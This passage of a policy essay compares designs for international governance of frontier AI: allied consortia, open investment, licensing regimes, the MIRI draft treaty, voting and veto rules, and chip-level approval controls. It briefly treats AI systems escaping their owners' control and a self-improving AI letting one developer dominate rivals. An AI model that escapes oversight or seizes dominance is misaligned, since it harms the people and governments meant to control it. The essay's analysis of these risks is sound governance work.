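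Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies. He compares it with the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, which the United States led and its allies joined in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. The example suits an allied project well, but such a project may not reassure rivals of the United States, who did not feel safer when Norway and Denmark helped pay for the F-35.

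### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes opening AI companies to foreign investment instead of creating an intergovernmental project. One or more companies would develop AGI under their home government's rules. Investors from almost anywhere, including strategic rivals, could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The home government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreign investors to sell. The company could place some data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

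Bostrom prefers this arrangement partly because it is close to the present situation. Governments would not have to negotiate a treaty or raise enormous sums, and the companies would have less reason to resist. It would also spread ownership more widely than an American state project, which would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's people. He argues that rival countries with a share in the profits and some votes would have an alternative to sabotage or competing at all costs. Wealthy and powerful people in those countries might also have invested their own money.

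He also argues that property rights are more dependable than international agreements. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology its scientists had helped to develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A Senate-ratified treaty is stronger, but Congress can override it with a later law. By contrast, the American Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

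This argument works better for a British pension fund than for a rival government. As Bostrom acknowledges, the United States can freeze or seize foreign assets in a national security crisis. In 2022 it and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A Chinese state fund would have to expect the same treatment in any serious confrontation, so its shares would be worth least when China most needed reassurance. A court might award compensation years later, but by then the balance of power could have changed completely.

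Shares also do more for the economic part of L than for the security part. Bostrom says this degree of participation is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. It might make them hurry less, and if racing became obviously suicidal, it might help persuade them to stop. He also allows that China might close its laboratories for an intergovernmental project, though it would not do so for an American company.

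One advantage of open investment over an allied consortium is that a rival can take part without a diplomatic invitation. But the United States would have to relax its controls on foreign investment, and a government worried about Chinese influence would probably limit China to a small, non-voting stake.

### Whether allies can reassure an excluded rival

A joint consortium could reassure rivals because its partners restrain one another. Belfield ranks an allied project above national and private ones for being peaceful and avoiding hostile competition, but last for feasibility. He thinks a group of governments can signal peaceful intentions better than a single government can. A rival might reasonably expect Germany or New Zealand to object if the United States proposed to use the system for conquest, and that expectation would lower L.

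MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, illustrate a related benefit with a calculation. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and four would have to agree, the chance that all four want it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, which may be roughly right for personal ambitions to rule but is much less plausible for policy towards China. Allies who share intelligence and military plans might all decide in the same crisis to use the system to disarm China. The consortium therefore gives outsiders less protection from its members than it gives the members' own citizens from a dictator.

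By Thompson's reasoning, a rival would also learn little about American intentions from the support of close allies. An excluded rival that had feared an American project would have good reason to see the consortium as the same bid for dominance, backed by more resources.

MacAskill concedes that his proposal is less likely than a UN-led global project to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". In their joint note, MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a consortium would have more military and economic power than a single state and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. But they think excluded countries would be more likely to take drastic action, including strikes, because the project might become a de facto world government. They therefore propose giving outsiders credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe, in addition to sharing the benefits.

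In the earlier model, both effects can occur together. Suppose that an attack on an American national project is worth 20 to the rival and costs 15. A consortium raises q from 0.3 to 0.45 because it pools its members' resources, and it halves r to 0.05 because a longer lead allows more careful work. The rival's expected loss if the project goes ahead rises from 40 to 50, so an attack is now worth 25. Suppose also that attacking the property of nine countries costs 22, which leaves the threat credible. If the consortium then spreads its data centres widely enough to cut the chance of successful sabotage from 0.5 to 0.4, an attack is worth only 20, and the rival drops the threat.

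The builder would be exempt here only because its project had become harder to attack. The rival would be more frightened, and would threaten the project again if it found a cheaper or more reliable method of sabotage. In the meantime, it could steal the weights or speed up its own work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if others insist that a race is under way. The paper is about American policy, but an alliance that funded the largest training runs and controlled the supply of chips would surely give China at least as strong a reason to race.

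They also criticize an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it to work on safety. In their view, he seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. The objection also applies to MacAskill's plan, because his consortium would use its lead the same way. Pausing for months to make its systems safe would also give a frightened rival more time to attack.

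Inviting China to join as an ordinary member would be of limited help. China would receive profits, information and some votes, but it would have to stop training frontier models without permission, while founders allied to the United States kept control of the data centres. This repeats the problem of 1946, since China would have to give up its own project first and then depend on the other members' good behaviour. Making China a founder would give it much more security, but MacAskill expects the United States to refuse, and Belfield's worries about espionage would apply most strongly.

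One compromise is to found the consortium with allies and bring in rivals later. Forethought suggests this in its study of Intelsat, though it accepts that including China could reduce both racing and the risk of war. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage of his plan. Starting small would save time, but a rival would have the strongest reason to attack before it joined, while the allies were pulling ahead and it could still stop or slow them. The founders would probably need at least an outline agreement with China before they began to pool their computing power.

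## One exclusive project or several licensed ones

China would have less to give up if a treaty let it keep its own laboratories. A treaty organization could grant licences to both the United States and China. Each would then rely on its own AI system for protection instead of a share in someone else's, but they would still be racing each other.

### From application to renewal

No international organization licenses frontier AI projects, so any description of the procedure has to be based on licensing in other fields. Governments would probably apply on behalf of their companies, since the treaty would bind only states. They would state how much computing power the project would use, where its chips were, how the developer would test the system for dangerous abilities, and who could access the weights. The licensing organization's own staff would check these claims by visiting data centres,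 questioning engineers and testing the developer's latest model. Member states would then approve the project, refuse it or approve a smaller version.

A single licence covering training through public release would commit the members before anyone knew what the system could do. Nuclear regulators have often handled a similar problem by issuing one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI licence could have separate stages for training, internal use and release. The internal-use stage would matter most to a rival, because a laboratory can use a finished model to automate its own research without selling it.

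License conditions might include a cap on computing power, a limit on automated research and a security standard to prevent theft. Anthropic has suggested some national rules of this kind to American legislators, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. It would also require companies to undergo independent safety assessments at least twice a year. These triggers concern accidents and misuse, so a rival that feared domination would want other conditions, such as a limit on how far one licensee could pull ahead.

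Inspectors would stay in the data centres to confirm that the chips were doing the declared work, and the developer would report changes such as a new cluster or training method. A licence might last a year, and the government would reapply before it expired and submit the inspection record. Short licences suit a technology that changes quickly, but fast AI research could outpace a slow review, as it could a treaty negotiation. The organization could not examine every training run in time, so it would have to license a programme of work within set limits.

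### Certifying governments instead of projects

An international body could also leave licensing to governments and check whether they do it properly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify state jurisdictions without examining individual companies or projects. They took the idea from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation but lets them license their own airlines.

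A few major states could start the organization and agree on minimum standards and a certification process. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that one standard would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Another could ban exports of chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. A government that wanted to keep trading would have to regulate its developers to the common standard.

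This arrangement would be much easier to run than international licensing. The organization would need fewer inspectors, companies would deal with a familiar national regulator, and governments would not have to show foreigners the details of every project. But these same features are weaknesses when the aim is to exempt projects from threats. China would have to trust an American regulator's judgment of an American laboratory because the regulator had been certified as generally competent. The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues expect to need a different approach. A rival probably fears those systems most, along with civilian systems that the developer's government takes over.

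Certification could still be useful as a first layer. National regulators could handle ordinary models, and the international body could reserve its own inspectors for the few projects that might bring dominance or escape control.

### What the MIRI draft would permit

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a draft agreement that would license very little. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think nobody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other state.

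The draft divides training runs by size:

| Computing power used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training runs in the middle band would be licensed, but no frontier project would fall within it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so even repeating that training would exceed the limit fourfold. Inspectors would check that licensed runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Companies could keep running existing models and build narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000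 in total in 2025.

The agreement bans research because a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the limit would achieve what had taken 81 times as much computing power when the agreement began. The coalition would have to either stop the research behind these gains or keep lowering the limit until it reached ordinary consumer computers.

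An Executive Council that governs the agreement, initially made up of the United States and China, would have the power to widen this permission. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of success in making AI safe, strong controls on misuse, and the creation of a globally monitored development project. So the two states most able to build superintelligence alone might end the halt by granting something close to an exclusive mandate. Other governments would have accepted the ban years earlier without knowing who would eventually be allowed to build superintelligence.

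The draft retains deterrent threats. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, coalition members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project aimed at superintelligence. A laboratory that stayed within the limits would be fairly safe, mainly because its work would not frighten anyone. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft also offers nothing to a government that wants permission to build a frontier system now.

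### Altman's three options

AI companies have also discussed the choice between licensing and a single project. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Huxiu adds that the report relies on two people familiar with the meeting and that OpenAI has not published the options as its strategy.

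One option was an agency modelled on the IAEA. Developers could continue their work, but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once their models reached certain capabilities. Altman preferred this option, which resembles a public proposal he and two colleagues made in 2023. It is unclear whether the agency could stop a release or enter a laboratory to examine an unfinished model. Without such powers it would provide certification, and another body would have to grant licences, just as the IAEA does not itself license reactors.

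Another was the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had once suggested an AI organization like CERN. In Altman's version, the main laboratories would merge or do their frontier work through one joint entity, which would supply models to participating countries. In July 2026, Huxiu reports, Hassabis proposed a much more limited step, a standards body to which companies would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release.

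A merger of laboratories would not create an exclusive mandate unless governments also banned the merged laboratory's competitors. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic merged and China's companies stayed outside, Beijing would face one larger American project instead of three. The merger might end the race within the United States but worsen the race with China.

In the remaining option, a single developer builds AI that improves itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and cuts competitors off from chips. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who once gave destroying the world's AI chips as an extreme example of what stopping dangerous projects might take, though he said at the time that he was not recommending it. Altman said of this option, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including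 one company dominating all rivals*. This option is also the outcome that MAIM is meant to prevent, since the company would be the only one with such AI and no one would have authorized it.

OpenAI reportedly plans to decide within a year which path to promote. Altman also told staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors while others worked out how to coordinate. This position is awkward for a supporter of international licensing, because every laboratory can give the same reason for accelerating until an agency exists.

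### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an industry body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American brokers.

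Governments have no reported part in running the AI authority. The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They then decided to proceed "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This is an important difference from FINRA, the authority's model. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A company could presumably leave the AI authority if it disliked a decision.

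The authority is supposed to help independent evaluators work inside companies and to set up a system for reporting incidents. Huxiu reports that the founders disagree about whether the authority should test models itself. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose the authority, arguing that it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

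Such a body could develop tests and inspection methods that a treaty organization later adopted, but it could not give multilateral authorization because no state takes part in its decisions. If American companies certified one another, the Chinese government would learn very little about how the US government would use their systems.

### Competition among licensees

Licensing several projects leaves each with a reason to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

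A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1 and another team's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a competitor as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's skill, a runner-up that trails the leader by Δ can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. The level it chooses is also its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader takes precautions only up to that point. With n teams, the leader's average lead is μ/(n + 1). If μ = e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

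If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(ne). The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Knowing how skilled competitors are makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees one close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. A licensing body should therefore be careful about sharing what its inspectors find. They could confirm that each project was keeping to its limits without telling competitors exactly how advanced it was, though this may not satisfy a rival that wants early warning of a bid for dominance.

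Sharing benefits would lower the risk by reducing enmity (e). If e falls to 0.5, the risk for two well-informed teams drops from 67 per cent to about 42 per cent, which is still very high. These percentages depend on severe assumptions: one winner takes everything, each team chooses its precautions only once, and skipping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible gap in skill. The risk is lower if skill matters more than this last assumption allows.

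The model also has no regulator. If a licensing body could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8, the risk would be at most 20 per cent however many teams competed. The case for licensing several projects therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can tell when a laboratory falls below that level. Inspectors can count chips but would find it much harder to judge whether engineers had spent enough time on a safety problem that nobody fully understands.

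In this model, a lone project has no reason to skip precautions. In practice, its managers might still hurry to please a president or save money, and a secret competitor would restart the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. An exclusive mandate that covered only its signatories would similarly last only until an outsider caught up.

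### The effect on threats

An exclusive mandate and a set of licences would change a rival's decision about sabotage in different ways. The table applies the earlier model of the threat, in which q is the chance that a foreign project dominates the rival and r is the chance that its owner loses control. The numbers are again invented. The two losses stay at 100 each, and sabotage works half the time and carries a loss of 15.

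| Design | q | r | Value of attacking | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project, no authorization | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | Credible |
| Two licensed projects, one of them the rival's | 0.1 | 0.15 | 12.5 | Not credible |
| Exclusive joint project, shared control holds | 0.1 | 0.05 | 7.5 | Not credible |
| Exclusive joint project, host can seize it | 0.4 | 0.05 | 22.5 | Credible |

Licensing lowers q because the rival has its own system and is less likely to face a foreign monopoly, but it raises r because both projects hurry. Each project's owners could also respond to an attack by damaging the other's data centres, which would raise the cost of attacking above 15.

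The exclusive project gives either the best result or the worst, depending on who actually controls it. In this example, a rival has less reason to attack it than a licensed project as long as q stays below 0.2. If the host broke the agreement, a rival that had closed its own laboratories would have little to fall back on. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leans against merging Western projects, mainly because it could concentrate power dangerously. Separate developers can limit one another, and a government that wanted to misuse AI would need the help of more than one. The essay concerns a project centralized under the United States, so real joint control would answer part of the objection, though members' citizens might still worry about what their governments could do together.

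One site would be easier to inspect and guard than several, but it would also be the only target. If concentrating the hardware raised the chance of successful sabotage from 0.5 to 0.8, an attack would be worth 12 with shared control and 36 without it. Members would probably not attack under shared control, but a hostile outsider with less to lose from a wider conflict might. Spreading the project over several countries would reduce this risk but require more inspection.

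Licensing several projects would produce more disputes than authorizing one. Any licensee could accuse any other of cheating, which makes two possible pairs of accuser and accused with two licensees and twenty with five, and every accuser would have a commercial reason to want a competitor's work stopped. Disputes could arise even if every licensee complied, because the same conditions affect projects differently. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a project whose algorithms were a year ahead would get three times as much as its competitors from the same allowance of computing power. Its competitors would call the cap unfair, and it would reply that it had broken no rule.

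Licensing several projects may remove the threat of attack but leave the world in more danger. In the table, the rival leaves the foreign licensed project alone, but its own project carries the same 15 per cent risk of lost control. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes control is about 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the joint project. The rival ignores most of this when it decides whether to attack, because sabotage abroad would not reduce the risk from its own project, but a treaty organization would have to consider the risks from both projects.

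### Licences below a threshold and a joint project above it

A mixed design would let states keep licensed projects up to some level of capability and reserve anything more powerful for a joint project. MacAskill's consortium would divide the work similarly, although it could also license other projects above its threshold. National systems would preserve some balance of power if the joint project failed or its host seized it. States would also race less over the most dangerous step because they would take it together.

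A fixed compute threshold would become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose that states may train models with up to 10²⁶ FLOP and that the joint project uses 10²⁷. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, national projects would match the joint project's original capability in a little over two years without exceeding the limit. The organization would have to lower the limit, restrict research or keep the joint project moving ahead, but keeping it ahead would make safety depend on speed again.

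States might also prepare to break out of the treaty. If a country's chips can complete the largest permitted training run in a month, they can complete one ten times larger in ten months. If inspectors noticed the violation at once, other governments would have most of a year to respond. But a country with ten times as many chips could finish the larger run in a month, so the treaty should limit the size of clusters as well as training runs.

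Some of these problems come from using computing power as a stand-in for capability. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people's abilities. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

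Such thresholds could mark where national licences end and joint work begins. They would track capability more closely than a count of training operations, but inspectors could measure it only once a model, or at least an early version, existed. Perplexity may also miss what rivals fear most, because further training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A treaty would probably need both a limit on computing power to decide who may start a training run and a limit on tested abilities to decide who may continue.

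Licensing alone seems the better choice while the leading states have similar capabilities, progress is slow enough for inspectors to follow, and neither state would trust the other with the only system. An exclusive project becomes more attractive if losing control of the AI is the greater danger and members can detect secret competitors, but only if no host can seize the system. The mixed design needs less trust at the start than a full merger, since the United States and China could license their existing projects first and build the joint one after their inspectors had worked together for a while. But it gives great power to whoever sets the threshold, because lowering it could shut down a national project that had broken no rule.

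## Voting rules and the power to block

A rival that could lose its own project if the threshold were lowered will want a vote on the threshold, and preferably a veto. If it has no veto, other members can approve a project it still fears, and their approval gives it little reason to drop its threats. But a veto would let it block the project for any reason or demand payment for its consent.

### How existing bodies count votes

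Under unanimity, every member has a veto. NATO admits a new member only if all existing members agree. Twenty-eight of its thirty members had ratified Sweden's accession by the autumn of 2022. Turkey and Hungary, which had no reason to fear a Swedish attack, delayed it until early 2024. A unanimity rule would fully protect a rival of an AI project, but it would also let members that the project did not threaten block it when they could gain from delay.

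The IAEA's Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority. Under its *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, each member has one vote, a tie defeats the proposal and abstentions do not count. On 9 September 2026 the 35-member Board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, the first such report in 20 years. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, so only 26 votes counted and 14 would have been enough. Russia and China voted against the report but could not stop it, though they can still veto any sanctions in the Security Council, as Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* notes. An AI body with this rule could approve an American project over China's objection without making China any less afraid of it.

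A supermajority rule lets a minority block a decision, but usually only if several states vote together. The IAEA Board needs a two-thirds majority to set its budget or appoint a Director General. In March 2009 the leading candidate, Yukiya Amano of Japan, fell one vote short, according to The Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. He won in July by 23 votes to 11 because one member abstained, which reduced the number he needed from 24 to 23. When all 35 members vote, twelve can block a two-thirds decision, so Russia and China would need ten others to join them. When the Board voted on Iran, only one other member did.

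The agency's General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, also needs a two-thirds majority to amend the statute or suspend a member's privileges. Its members try to settle matters without a vote, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2024).

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's votes depend mainly on its quota, which is its financial contribution. A simple majority can approve loans, while major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has had about 16.5 per cent of the votes since 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. The other members together have only about 83.5 per cent, so the United States alone can block changes to the IMF itself, though not an ordinary loan.

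The United States has used its power to block IMF decisions, if only through inaction. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give China and other emerging economies more votes. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that most members had approved the reforms, but that they could not take effect without the United States, which then held 16.75 per cent of the votes. Congress took more than five years to approve them, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*.

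The United States can also use its veto to block changes that would end it. Strictly applying the IMF's own formula would cut the American share to 13.99 per cent and end the veto, according to Boston University researchers, but changing either the quotas or the formula requires 85 per cent of the vote (Boston University, 2025). The IMF's 16th review of quotas left the shares unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. An AI body that allocated votes by computing power would face the same problem much sooner. The shares could be out of date within two or three years, and a member that had lost its lead could still block a revision.

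A very high threshold may not suit the largest member. Research by Dennis Leech, cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), found that the United States has far more power in the IMF than its share of the votes suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises. Each increase lets smaller groups block decisions too, and at 100 per cent the smallest member would have as much power to block as the United States. Leech also found that the 85 per cent rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions.

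Under a double majority, a proposal has to pass two counts. Most laws in the Council of the European Union need 55 per cent of the member states, which now means 15 of 27, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot stop a law by themselves. In September 2015 the Council voted to distribute asylum seekers among the members over the objections of Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the EU's highest court and lost, but Hungary still accepted nobody under the scheme. Even with a common court and budget, the EU could not make an outvoted member comply on a question it considered vital, so an AI treaty is unlikely to make China comply if China is outvoted.

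A double majority for AI might require approval from most of the states that host frontier projects and from most of the other members. If only the United States and China hosted such projects, a majority of the hosts would require both, so each would effectively have a veto.

### The votes in MacAskill's consortium

MacAskill's plan for Forethought combines weighted votes with a supermajority. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission, and 23 per cent would be for sale. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, and because the other shareholders would have only 48 per cent between them, none could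 pass without the United States.

Whether the United States would need anyone else's votes depends on who buys the shares for sale. Companies and individuals can buy them but get no votes, and unsold shares presumably carry none either. The proposal does not specify whether the two-thirds threshold applies to all shares or only to those with votes. The table is based on the second reading. Its results are calculated from the proposal, and MacAskill does not give them himself.

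| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of votes | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, because governments have bought the whole 23 per cent | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 23 per cent | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The last row is possible because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board, and countries in good standing would receive their shares without investing. In the middle row, the United States would need a partner to control major decisions once other governments had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. But the consortium would sell these shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the United States might control major decisions alone in the early years, when members would be choosing a laboratory and agreeing on a safety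 policy.

If two-thirds meant two-thirds of all shares, including unsold ones, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, which is almost all that the other founders hold, until more shares were sold.

MacAskill's summary also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision, and this condition is the real check on the United States. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five partners and any four founders could block it, whoever had bought the remaining shares. However, the voting clause of his draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Because amending the treaty is a major decision, that clause would let the United States rewrite the treaty alone until other governments had bought enough shares to stop it. The omission is probably an oversight, but it would matter a great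 deal if negotiators copied the text.

The list of major decisions also leaves out starting a training run and permitting another member to train a large model, though it includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and deciding which countries are in good standing. The United States could apparently make both omitted decisions alone, within a safety policy that needs two-thirds approval. A rival would worry about these two more than about most of the decisions on the list. Dividing the model weights among the founders, if it proves technically feasible, would give them a separate check on the finished system, since two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

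China could not block a major decision even if it bought all 23 per cent, because the founders would still have 67 per cent. Blocking requires more than a third of the vote, and China would have only 33 per cent even if every country in good standing voted with it. It would also need the support of at least one founder. The additional consent rule would give China no say, because it would not be a founder.

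### When members cannot agree

A veto stops a project only if the project needs approval to continue. A permanent member can veto a Security Council mandate, but the builder could continue without the mandate and face the same threats as before. The MIRI draft treaty makes refusal more effective because it prohibits large training runs from the start.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, deadlock between the United States and China stops development. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so a proposed change fails if the two countries disagree. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Before a medium-sized training run begins, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology, even above the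 main limit on computing power, but either government can veto these exemptions.

Deadlock can weaken the limits when the rules need tightening. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a computing threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If they disagreed, the old threshold would return, and more efficient training would let developers build stronger models within it. The draft's ban on research might not prevent this, because extending it to a new field for more than thirty days would also need both governments' approval.

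The vetoes may also weaken enforcement. The technical body can pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, but each government can veto the body's decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause of an American run. The Council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. If these approvals need consensus like its other decisions, a suspected government could block an inspection of its own data centre. The draft partly compensates for this by letting both countries keep gathering intelligence on each other.

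Consensus preserves whatever rule is already in force. The most cautious member can keep a ban in place, and the least cautious can block restrictions on what is already permitted. A rival that mainly fears losing a race would want a ban that only consensus can lift, at least until it took the lead.

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mineral exploration on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has approval rules that favour applicants. Under a 1994 agreement, once its technical commission has recommended a project, the Authority's council can refuse it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers, which represent different groups of states. If the council doesn't decide in time, normally 60 days, the project is automatically approved. This suits mining companies, which might otherwise wait for years, and an AI developer would probably like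 the same rule. But a rival would be very unlikely to give up sabotaging an AI project that was approved only because a council missed a deadline.

### Approval built into the chips

The MIRI draft depends on governments to stop a training run that lacks approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, explores how AI chips could do this themselves. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless it has passed safety checks. Each approving government would digitally sign any new rules with its own secret key, and the chip would check these signatures before installing the update.

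The designers can require signatures from all the approvers or from a smaller number. If k of n approvers must sign, n − k + 1 refusals block a decision. Aarne and Petrie suggest different requirements for different decisions. The table applies these requirements to a hypothetical group of five governments.

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | Result if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
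| Adopt new rules | 5 | 1 | The old rules stay until they expire |
| Extend the old rules | 3 | 3 | Chips lock down or return to basic rules |
| Let a particular chip operate | 1 | 5 | That chip stops working |

Rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could avoid a stricter update by not installing it. But if every extension needed all five signatures, one government could threaten to shut down the world's AI chips unless the others met its demands. Letting a majority extend the old rules would remove that threat. The rule in the last row protects users from political pressure, because a chip would lose its licence only if all five governments refused.

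Choosing how many signatures an extension should require is hard. If one were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. If many were needed, a small group could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. The greatest danger is a government that has learned to bypass the controls on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they are running, or that the signing devices could refuse to approve two conflicting versions. A government could still move some chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them.

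Another fallback is a permanent set of basic rules that chips would return to when the current rules expired. These might allow small computations and the use of models already known to be safe, but not frontier research. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto openly. Research chips would then stop whenever the approvers disagreed, while chips that only ran finished models would continue under the basic rules. This version is probably the most useful for exemption, because a rival could stop the work it feared without shutting down hospitals and banks. It might therefore be able to veto credibly and have less need for sabotage. However, Aarne and Petrie expect basic rules to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

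Major states would probably insist on a veto over new rules, because without one a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country, or force the leading developer to share its technology. Smaller states might share one signature. But each additional veto makes the rules harder to tighten, since the government most willing to take risks can block the change.

A working system of this kind would solve part of the enforcement problem, because a refusal would stop the chips without anyone imposing sanctions. A country with its own chip industry could eventually escape the system by making chips without the controls, but others would have some time to respond. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought sufficiently secure controls were probably still two to five years away.

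### The price of consent

A member with a veto can offer its consent in exchange for other benefits. In January 2024, three days after Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's accession to NATO, the United States approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. Hungary's parliament approved the accession in February, three days after Hungary agreed to buy four more Swedish fighters. Sweden had also tightened its terrorism laws, which addressed a public complaint by Turkey, but the aircraft deals had no bearing on whether Sweden would be a good ally.

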